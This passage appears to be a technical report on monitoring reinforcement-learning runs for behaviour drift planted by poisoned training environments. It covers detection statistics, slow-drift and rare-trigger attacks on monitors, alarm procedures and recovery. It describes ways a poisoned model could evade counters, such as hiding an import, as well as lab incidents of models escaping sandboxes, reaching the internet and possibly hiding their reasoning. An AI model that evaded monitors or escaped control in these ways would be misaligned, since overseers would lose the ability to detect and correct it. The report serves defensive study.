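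None of these studies tested a monitor of unrewarded features, so they don't establish how much of an attack one would catch. Their claims of stealth don't establish this either. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers use "stealthy" for several properties, including normal performance on clean data and a small share of poisoned data. A poison could have both properties and still change how often a model imports one package. The estimates below therefore rest on arithmetic and older research into other kinds of detector.

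### Shifts smaller than the tolerance

With a tolerance of one percentage point, csvlark can rise from 0.1% of solutions to 1.1% without triggering an alarm. Over 10 million coding tasks, about 110,000 programs would include the package instead of 10,000.

A monitor with no tolerance still has a limit, which depends on its sample size. Suppose a team samples 10,000 outputs and finds no csvlark at all. The highest rate $p$ that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that would leave the sample empty 5% of the time:

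$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000} = 0.03\%.$$

At that rate, 10 million outputs would contain 3,000 cases. To lower the limit to 300 cases, the team would need to check 100,000 outputs and find none. The harm depends on the behaviour. Three thousand imports of a working package would give its owner a small foothold, but 3,000 programs that send customers' passwords to a stranger would be a serious breach.

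It is also hard for an attacker to produce only a small shift. In the earlier model of training, a steady reward uplift of 10 percentage points raised csvlark's log-odds by 0.05 per step. At that pace, its share takes 48 steps to rise from 0.1% to 1.1%, and another 48 to reach 11%. The share would stay under the tolerance only if the advantage faded at the right time, and the attacker can't see the logs that would show when that is. A weak advantage is safer for the attacker, but it might not raise the share much.

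The best defense is to raise an alarm at the first occurrence of anything whose normal rate should be zero. If an environment's tasks need no network, a single attempt to reach an outside host is enough. The team can also write a list of approved packages and have the sandbox refuse the rest. The team has to choose the list itself, because one copied from the supplier's sandbox would include csvlark, which came preinstalled there.

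Strict rules create a lot of work. If 3% of 10,000 imports are new names, as in the earlier example, someone has to review about 300 names, which takes 25 hours at five minutes each. Refusing a package can also make some tasks unsolvable, so the model learns nothing from them. The rule also doesn't limit drift among approved packages, so it can't replace the ordinary tests.

Strict alarms are also easy to set off on purpose. Kloft and Laskov mention attackers who cause so many false alarms that the operator turns the system off. In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020), Korycki and Krawczyk describe a similar problem for systems that relearn when their data change. An attacker can trigger a false alarm by injecting fake drift while the data are stable, or slow the system's adaptation by injecting poisoned data during a real change.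 A training lab has one advantage, because its log records the environment behind each alarm. If one supplier's tasks produce 300 alarms, the team can return that supplier's whole package of tasks instead of reviewing each alarm.

### Behaviour confined to rare inputs

An average can hide a strong habit that appears on few prompts. Suppose poisoning makes the model import csvlark in 90% of its solutions to 0.05% of prompts, perhaps those that mention one company's file format. Elsewhere its behaviour doesn't change. The overall share rises by about

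$$0.90 \times 0.05\% = 0.045 \text{ percentage points}.$$

If csvlark's normal share is 0.1%, the earlier sample size formula gives about 95,000 outputs per checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting this rise. Ten outputs would be plenty if they all came from the affected prompts, because about nine would import the package, but those prompts are hard to find.

A general probe set will often miss the affected prompts. If the team picks 1,000 prompts at random, there is a 61% chance that none is affected. To have a 95% chance of seeing the habit at least once, the team would need about 6,700 prompts with one output each.

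A secret trigger is even harder to detect because ordinary prompts may never contain it, in which case sampling more of them doesn't help. Without the trigger, the poisoned model in the table above had nearly the same safety score as the clean one, so there may have been no difference to detect. The gender assumption that model diffing missed had no trigger, but it also rarely appeared in answers to general prompts.

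### What training leaves in the logs

Inputs that are rare in use can't be equally rare in training. Reinforcement learning strengthens a behaviour only if the model produces it and earns a reward, so the run has to visit the affected prompts many times. Guo and colleagues sampled eight rollouts per prompt and trained for five epochs, or passes through the data. Their 200 poisoned prompts therefore produced

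$$200 \times 8 \times 5 = 8{,}000 \text{ rollouts}.$$

With about 8,000 clean maths problems, the whole run produced about 328,000 rollouts. The trigger therefore appeared in about one in 41 training rollouts, although customers might never type it.

The harmful answers should have been visible too. If the poisoned training prompts behaved like the test prompts, the harmful share of their rollouts rose from about 14% to 67%. By the end, 1.6% of all rollouts in the maths training run would then have contained harmful material. Someone who read 180 random rollouts from that stage would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful answer. But the harmful share of all rollouts would have risen by only 1.3 percentage points, and a team might not think to scan maths answers for harmful content.

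The scan has to cover the whole rollout. Guo and colleagues also attacked a model that reasons at length before it answers. The harmful part came only after a long stretch of ordinary reasoning, and the attack succeeded slightly more often when the reasoning was longer. A search limited to the first 30 tokens, the default in Diff Mining, would probably miss the harmful part.

The model may also have learned more than the logs show. A smaller Qwen model's rate of harmful behaviour rose from 21.7% to 81.9% on two tests of agents and code outside the training tasks. A team can see from the suspicious rollouts that something is wrong, but it would have to test the model more widely to find out how far the behaviour extends.

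The argument from sampling fails if someone planted the behaviour before reinforcement learning began. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned a model through supervised examples, then trained it with GRPO on 200 clean retail tasks. After three epochs, task success had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the model still leaked data in 99.6% of triggered tasks, compared with 99.7% before. None of the training tasks contained the trigger, so the training neither triggered the leak nor penalised it. A team that used this starting model as its reference would have measured no drift in the leak rate.

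A team therefore has to inspect supervised data separately. Boisvert and colleagues ran four safety classifiers over their poisoned recordings. The best result was for web browsing, where one classifier caught 69% of the poisoned recordings and flagged no clean ones. It would still have left more than 370 poisoned recordings in the data. In a related test, as few as 225 had some effect, so filtering of this quality can't be the only defence.

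Monitoring also requires keeping the rollouts. A lab whose log files stop early, as those of Raj and colleagues did, could lose most of the evidence.

### Separate slices and undisclosed probes

Measuring each environment separately makes use of this concentration. If all 200 poisoned prompts formed their own environment, the harmful share there would rise by 53 percentage points instead of 1.3. If they were scattered through an environment of 2,000 tasks, the share would rise by about five points.

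A team can also divide the prompts by properties such as length, file format or phrases that many tasks share. Guo and colleagues admit that their trigger is long, which makes it easier to detect. A separate count for unusually long prompts might therefore have isolated the poisoned ones, though they didn't test this.

Finer slicing greatly increases the number of tests and leaves fewer outputs in each. With 50 slices in each of 20 environments and 200 features, a team would make 200,000 comparisons at every checkpoint. At a 1% false alarm rate, about 2,000 of them would flag a change even if nothing had changed. The finest slices therefore make sense only for packages, hosts and other features that are highly valuable to an attacker.

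Some habits spread beyond the tasks where the model learned them, and for these the team also needs probes. It should keep the probe prompts secret, because an attacker who had them could try to make the model behave normally on those prompts alone. Without them, the attacker would have to make it behave normally on all similar prompts. This secrecy is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, since the prompts act like a key and the attacker may still know the method.

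Keeping the prompts secret prevents outsiders from checking the results, and the team has to keep the prompts out of training data and replace them if they leak. When it replaces them, it should run the old and new sets side by side on several checkpoints, because otherwise a change of prompts could look like a change in the model. Even if the set stays secret, it won't reveal a trigger that the team doesn't know about.

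### Slow change and a moving reference

A monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour can learn to accept an attack. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) showed this for a system that detects sudden floods of internet traffic. The system relearned the normal pattern every week from the previous week's traffic. When an attacker increased the traffic on the targeted links by 5% a week for three weeks, the chance of missing a flood rose from about 4% to 50%.

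The same group's longer paper, *Antidote* (2009), studied such attacks in more detail. With an increase of 15% a week, the detector missed more than 70% of floods after three weeks. Before relearning, the detector discarded any traffic it had flagged as abnormal, but in the slower attacks this removed only about 5% of the added traffic.

Rubinstein and colleagues ran this part of the study on artificial traffic that stayed stable from week to week, because the real traffic changed too much for the detector to work consistently even without an attack. They remark that such a system can't tell harmless drift from poisoning when its data keep changing, and a model in training changes at every step.

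Kloft and Laskov worked out how much effort a slow attack takes against a simple detector. It stores the average of $n$ data points and accepts any new point within a distance $r$ of that average. In one version, $n$ stays fixed, and each new point takes the place of an average one. One accepted point can then move the average by at most $r/n$. To move it by $D$ times the distance $r$, an attacker needs at least

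$$N_{\text{moving}} = D\,n$$

points. If the detector instead keeps every point it has ever accepted, $n$ grows and each new point counts for less. The steps then add up to a logarithm, and the attacker needs roughly

$$N_{\text{all}} \approx n\,(e^{D}-1)$$

points. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $D = 5$, that is 5,000 points for the fixed window and about 147,000 for the full history. An earlier paper had already found the exponential growth, and Kloft and Laskov added the case of the window.

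Suppose the tolerance for the csvlark package's share is one percentage point and the lab checks 50 successive checkpoints. The share could rise by up to 50 points without an alarm if the lab compares each checkpoint with the previous one, but by only one point if it compares each with the starting model.

A fixed reference is the obvious defense against slow change, but it handles legitimate change poorly. Clean training moves many features away from the starting model, so the team has to widen the tolerances for those features to avoid constant alarms. If a feature moves by eight points in clean runs, a tolerance of eight lets an attacker move it almost as far without triggering an alarm. A fixed reference therefore works best for features that hardly move in clean training.

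Rubinstein and colleagues made their detector harder to mislead by replacing averages with medians and similar measures, which a few extreme values barely affect. Poisoning then had little effect on what it learned. A lab could similarly take the median across several sibling runs. If csvlark's share is 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2% and 12% in five runs, the average is 2.5% but the median is still 0.1%. The five runs would need to use tasks from different suppliers, since a shared poison would shift the median too.

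A limit on each supplier's influence would also help. Kloft and Laskov proved that an attacker who controls a small enough fraction of the data can shift their detector only by a limited amount. Their proof doesn't carry over to language models, where 2% was enough for Guo and colleagues, but a lab can still cap the number of tasks it takes from one source. It would then have more suppliers to vet. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) extends the question to neural networks that monitor industrial control systems and keep learning as new data arrive.

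### Features that nobody logs

The monitor can't detect drift in a feature it doesn't log, however many outputs it checks. An attacker who knows which features are logged can change one that isn't, such as a default setting inside a function call, while imports, hosts and answer length stay the same.

An overall measure of drift is too coarse to catch a habit that isn't logged. In the earlier example, csvlark's rise to 10% of solutions added only about 0.002 per token to the KL divergence from the starting model. The divergences of Batjargal and Tomuro's two unpoisoned coding runs differed by 0.08, so a habit with an effect similar to csvlark's would be indistinguishable from variation between runs.

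Model diffing can find some features the monitor doesn't log, and the team can then add a counter for each one. To learn what still gets through, the lab needs a red team, people who attack the system on its behalf and who should know the monitor as well as a real attacker might. They would alter a copy of an environment to teach a harmless but recognisable habit, then train a model on it in isolation. Some runs should be left unaltered to measure false alarms, and the people who read the alarms shouldn't know which runs are altered.

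Testing the monitor this way is expensive because each trial requires a training run. If the monitor catches all ten of ten planted habits, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To bring that limit below 5%, it would have to catch 59 out of 59. Using smaller models makes that many trials affordable, but the habits may spread differently in a large model. The lab also has to keep the altered tasks and the resulting models strictly separate from its real ones.

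Kloft and Laskov object to this whole approach, arguing that experiments can't establish security because they measure what happens on average, while security concerns anything an attacker might do. They prefer proofs about specific attacks on specific systems. They are right about the limits of experiments, since a red team tests only the attacks it thinks of, and a real attacker may think of another. But a proof needs a precise description of the system, and nobody has one for a large language model in training. Experiments are still useful when an evasion succeeds, because the team can then close the gap it exposed.

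A lab that can run only a few trials should probably start by testing a habit planted through supervised examples before reinforcement learning. In the experiment by Boisvert and colleagues, such a habit survived three epochs of clean training on tasks where it had no occasion to appear, so the later rollouts may contain nothing for the monitor to find.

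## What should a training team do when an alarm fires?

When an alarm fires, a training team has to decide whether to keep training on the suspect environment while people investigate. Delay can be harmful because a run may end within hours. The second branch that Raj and colleagues trained finished its 40 steps in 5 hours and 34 minutes, about eight minutes per step, so a team that left an evening alarm until morning would have found the run complete. But thousands of tests will produce false alarms even in a clean run, and a team that stopped for each one would get little training done. The team should therefore agree before the run on what it will record, which alarms stop training, and who decides.

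### What to record, and when

The routine below is a judgement based on the measurements and attacks described so far. Nobody has tested it on a poisoned run.

| When | What the team records or runs |
|---|---|
| Every step | For each rollout: text, environment, version of the weights, each part of the reward, feature counts, hosts contacted, processes started |
| Every checkpoint | Outputs on the probe set, drift tests for each environment, new packages and hosts, a hash of the weights |
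| Every few checkpoints | A model diff, to find features that need a new counter |
| On suspicion | Reward uplift, rewritten solutions, replaced files, larger samples, short retraining branches |

Text takes up little space. The branch that Raj and colleagues trained in under six hours produced 251,906 rollouts. If every rollout had reached the 49,152-token limit, the text would take up 50 GB at about four bytes per token, or perhaps twice that in Indian scripts, which need more bytes per character. One copy of the model's 30 billion weights takes up about 60 GB, so saving all the text would take about as much space as one or two extra checkpoints.

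Checkpoints take more storage. The researchers saved one every five steps, for a total of eight copies, or 480 GB. To resume training exactly, a team also needs the optimiser's state, which adds about 360 GB to each copy for the common Adam optimiser. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) lists a crash around step 80 because checkpoints had filled the disk. Verma suggests keeping only the last two on that disk and copying checkpoints to separate storage. A team that saved every five steps but skipped the copying could go back ten steps at most, which may not reach the start of a slow rise.

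Probes require some extra sampling. About 1,700 outputs per checkpoint are enough to detect one feature's rise from 0.2% to 1%. Eight checkpoints therefore require 13,600 outputs, about 5% of the number produced in training.

Verma recommends one log line per rollout, with the full text, the tool calls, a digest of their results, each part of the reward, and the versions of the reward and parsing code. If the volume is too high, Verma would log only a sample of the training rollouts. For drift monitoring, the feature counts should still cover every rollout, because a 10% sample would contain only about a tenth of the csvlark solutions. A digest might leave out a README that recommends csvlark, so the team should keep one full copy of each task's files.

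### What one team's telemetry caught

Verma's instruments for watching a model's internals added about 9% to the cost of a run. The table also includes the transcript log.

| Instrument | Schedule | What it showed, or should catch |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from a reference model on neutral text | Every 25 to 50 steps | Should catch general drift |
| Direction in which internal activations shift | Every checkpoint | Differed between two stable runs that scored 0.555 and 0.650 |
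| Spread of tokens across the model's expert subnetworks | Every checkpoint | Should catch a collapse onto a few experts |
| Check on stale rollouts | Every update | Should catch rollouts too old to learn from safely |
| Size of weight changes | After the run | No weight moved by more than 1% of the original weights' standard deviation |
| Transcript audit | Every rollout, or a sample | A search agent that didn't base its answers on what it found |

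The transcript audit is the most relevant to unrewarded features. As the search agent exploited the scoring, its reward rose, so the reward curve looked healthy and the exploit was visible only in the transcripts.

The activation measurements show how easily a new instrument could raise a false alarm. In the better of the two stable runs, the shift changed sign at step 125 while the validation score stayed high. Verma warns that someone who trusted the sign alone might have stopped the run just as it was settling into a better state. That interpretation is also uncertain, because Verma calls the link between direction and ability correlational, and the book describes the movement as outward then inward in one chapter and inward then outward in another.

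Verma ran most of these experiments on one or a few GPUs and studied ordinary failures, not attacks. The experiments are good evidence that a small team can run regular probes, but they provide little evidence about how well the probes would work on a large mix of purchased environments. Verma also lists an automatic alarm for rising reward with falling accuracy as an unsolved problem, so people still had to read the curves.

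### Why one KL figure isn't enough

The KL probe could miss a new preference for the csvlark package. If the probe's neutral text contains no import statements, the preference will hardly affect the result.

Better text would not make the figure easy to interpret, because KL divergence adds up every change in the model's output, and very different changes can give the same total. In the earlier example, csvlark's rise from 0.1% of solutions to 10% gave a divergence of 0.37 per solution. If the share of solutions that open with a comment went from 50% to 90% instead, the divergence of the later model from the reference would be

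$$0.90\,\ln\frac{0.90}{0.50} + 0.10\,\ln\frac{0.10}{0.50} = 0.37 .$$

Verma uses the forward version of the measure, which usually means averaging over the reference model's outputs instead of the later model's. By that measure, the comments score 0.51 and csvlark scores 0.10, so the harmless change looks five times as large as the dangerous one.

Verma says a higher KL means only "more changed" and compares runs only at the same training step. A sudden rise in KL is a good reason to check the feature counters and run a model diff, though both are still worth doing when the curve is flat.

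### What AI labs say they do

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a staged monitor. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass possible problems to more compute-intensive automated investigators. The investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that the monitor uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors.

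OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity appears. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A run at the pace Raj and colleagues logged would complete about seven training steps in that hour.

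Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives more detail about environments. The company automatically reviews all of them before and during training runs, but people have to judge the flagged ones. By spring 2026, new environments were arriving faster than the system could vet them. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of them for reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration, and reinstated them only once they were fixed. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training for longer.

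One of Anthropic's examples is close to the drift this monitoring is meant to find. In February, a model in training began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had learned the habit in environments whose prompts did mention one. Code comments are a low priority for detecting an attacker, but here they showed that a habit had spread between environments.

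Both August posts focus on reward hacking, flawed environments and dangerous actions. Neither describes keeping a running count for each environment of unrewarded features such as imports, though a lab could keep one without publishing it. OpenAI's goblin counts are similar, but OpenAI made them to investigate a problem users had already noticed. A monitor that looks for dangerous actions would probably not flag csvlark.

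A drift log could also serve as evidence in broader safety reviews. Anthropic plans to check a representative sample of its production training data and rewards against Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and another before release.

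### Which alarms stop an environment

OpenAI's rule is to pause unless people can show that the alarm is false. This suits rare and serious alarms, but most drift alarms need a slower procedure.

| Level | Examples | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Contact with an outside host from a sealed sandbox; an unexplained tunnel; an attempt to install an unapproved package | Remove the environment at once and keep its rollouts | The engineer on call, with the security team |
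| Hold | A package exceeds its tolerance in one environment; an invented name recurs on unrelated tasks | Retest on fresh outputs; suspend the environment if the result holds | A reviewer from outside the environment's team |
| Review | Length, language or format moves outside the range of earlier clean runs | Keep training and look at the next checkpoint | The training team |

An alarm should move up a level if other evidence supports it. The switch to English in the multilingual model would start at "Review", but it should become a "Hold" as soon as the score on Indian-language questions also falls. A rise in csvlark should become a "Stop" if the team finds that the package's owner wrote the tasks.

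The deadline for a "Hold" should be set in steps, because the number of steps per hour varies between runs. If csvlark gains 0.05 in log-odds per step, its odds rise by about 65% during a ten-step wait, for example from 1% of solutions to 1.6%. That increase is tolerable for a working package but wouldn't be for code that leaks passwords.

Anthropic's experience with dismissed flags is a good reason to have someone outside the environment's team decide whether to dismiss an alarm. Reviewers who dismiss an alarm as false should write down why, and a different person should review a second alarm from the same environment. Anthropic says it is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

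Removing one environment is enough only if the problem lies in its tasks. A security flaw in the sandbox software exposes every environment that uses it. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them exploited a misconfiguration to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October 2026, after adding safeguards.

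The team should also use a confirmed problem to improve monitoring of the next run. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that existing tests had missed. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole action sequences. A team that confirms the csvlark attack could likewise add data-file tasks to its probe set.

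### Choosing a response

Stopping an environment prevents further reinforcement but doesn't remove what the model has already learned. The available responses differ mainly in how much of that learning they undo.

| Response | What it addresses | What can remain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine the environment | Further reinforcement by its tasks | The habit already learned | Low |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Everything learned since that checkpoint | Anything learned before it | The training since then |
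| Filter reused rollouts | Spread through saved outputs | The habit in the current model | Low, if the log names each rollout's environment |
| Retrain without the environment | Its whole effect on the run | Anything planted in the starting model | High |
| Distil from a clean checkpoint | Habits that appear on the distillation prompts | Triggers absent from those prompts | A short training run |

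If csvlark reaches 10% of solutions before the team quarantines the data-file tasks, its share may well stay near 10%. Training on other environments will reduce its use only if the package makes solutions there less likely to pass. The data leak that Boisvert and colleagues planted also survived reinforcement learning on clean tasks.

Flawed environments are still worth quarantining promptly, because they can teach a model more than one narrow habit. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that its monitors or reviewers had found open to reward hacking. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training and several public models misbehaved less. The experiment concentrated on flawed environments, so it doesn't show what effect a single flawed environment would have in a large mix, and it concerned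 reward hacking rather than planted preferences.

To undo what the model learned, the team can go back to an earlier checkpoint, as Anthropic did after it noticed the notes to the reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments so that the model wouldn't learn the habit again. The team should choose a checkpoint saved before the suspect tasks arrived, even if the alarm fired later. In the csvlark example, the checkpoint from step 380 may look normal, but the model had already trained on the suspect tasks by then, so the team should return to step 300. The 40-step run described above used about 18 GPU-hours per step on 128 GPUs. At that rate, repeating 100 steps would take about 1,800 GPU-hours.

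The team also has to empty the queue of rollouts waiting to be used, since some systems train on outputs that are many steps old. It has to remove rollouts saved for later supervised training too, because they can carry a habit into the next model, as happened with the goblins. Removing every rollout from the suspect environment is safer than removing only the solutions that import csvlark, because the same tasks may have taught a second habit that nobody has found.

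Full retraining makes sense when the suspect tasks were present from the beginning, or when the team can't tell when the drift began. To retrain, the team needs a starting model it trusts.

### Recovery by distillation

In distillation, one model learns to reproduce another's token probabilities. A team can use a clean checkpoint as the teacher and the damaged model as the student. The best evidence that this can reverse drift comes from Raj and colleagues. Their second branch's F1 score on XQuAD-Indic, which asks for short phrases from Indian-language passages, fell from 50.44 to 17.67 during 20 steps of training against a learned judge. They then distilled the earlier checkpoint into the damaged model for 20 steps, and F1 rose to 47.13, recovering about 90% of the loss.

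The training used no task reward. At each position, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the teacher's most likely tokens. Half of the loss came from a term that penalised the student for giving low probability to tokens that were still likely under the teacher.

The answers were still somewhat longer than the teacher's, with a median of 26 characters compared with 18. About 83% of them were mainly in an Indian script, but Raj and colleagues give no matching figure for the teacher, so it is unclear whether that feature recovered. They scored the repaired model only on this benchmark. Its performance on maths or code may have changed, and it may have lost whatever it had learned from training with the judge. A team with a clean checkpoint could simply use it, so distillation is worth the extra training only if the student keeps some later improvement that the teacher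 lacks.

It might also work less well on a rare package. If the clean checkpoint gives csvlark a probability of 0.1% after the word "import", the name may not be among the teacher's most likely tokens. The student could then keep much of its preference for csvlark, depending on how the loss treats the remaining tokens. If the teacher is poisoned, the student will learn the poisoned habit too.

### Why the drift score should stay out of the reward

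A team with a reliable counter for csvlark could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the counter detects the package. The feature would then affect the reward, and its count would become a poor measure of what the model does.

Suppose csvlark raises the pass rate by 0.25 and the penalty for importing it is 0.30. A solution that imports the package openly then earns 0.05 less on average than one that uses the csv module. But if the counter detects only import statements, a solution that builds the package's name from pieces of text and loads the package by that name avoids the penalty and keeps the 0.25. If the model ever samples such solutions, training will favour them, and the count will fall towards zero while the model keeps using csvlark. A log of loaded modules would still reveal this, as long as the team had kept that log out of the reward too.

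When Anthropic adapted a classifier for sandbox escapes to its training environments, it modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it, but Anthropic doesn't say how. One option would be to leave flagged rollouts out of the update instead of giving them a low score. This would weaken the incentive without removing it, because solutions the counter misses would still earn their higher reward. Removing the suspect tasks is better because it removes the advantage that made csvlark worth hiding.

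A monitor's signal can also enter the reward by accident. Anthropic found that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its runs to train on the model's private reasoning. It tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. OpenAI made a similar mistake and presented evidence that the reasoning was still useful for monitoring afterwards. Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. A limited accident needn't ruin a monitor, but a deliberate penalty on every rollout would probably put the model under much stronger pressure to hide.

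A general KL penalty is less risky because it doesn't target any particular counter. Verma recommends a coefficient of at least 0.001 when reward rises but the model drifts from its starting point and does worse on held-out tests. Once training penalizes KL, the total KL is no longer an independent check, but the package and host counts remain independent.

Repeatedly restarting a run until no alarm fires can also weaken the monitor, because a run that passes may have drifted in ways the monitor doesn't measure. This selection pressure is far weaker than that of a penalty at every training step, but the team should still reserve some counters and probe prompts for a final check before release.
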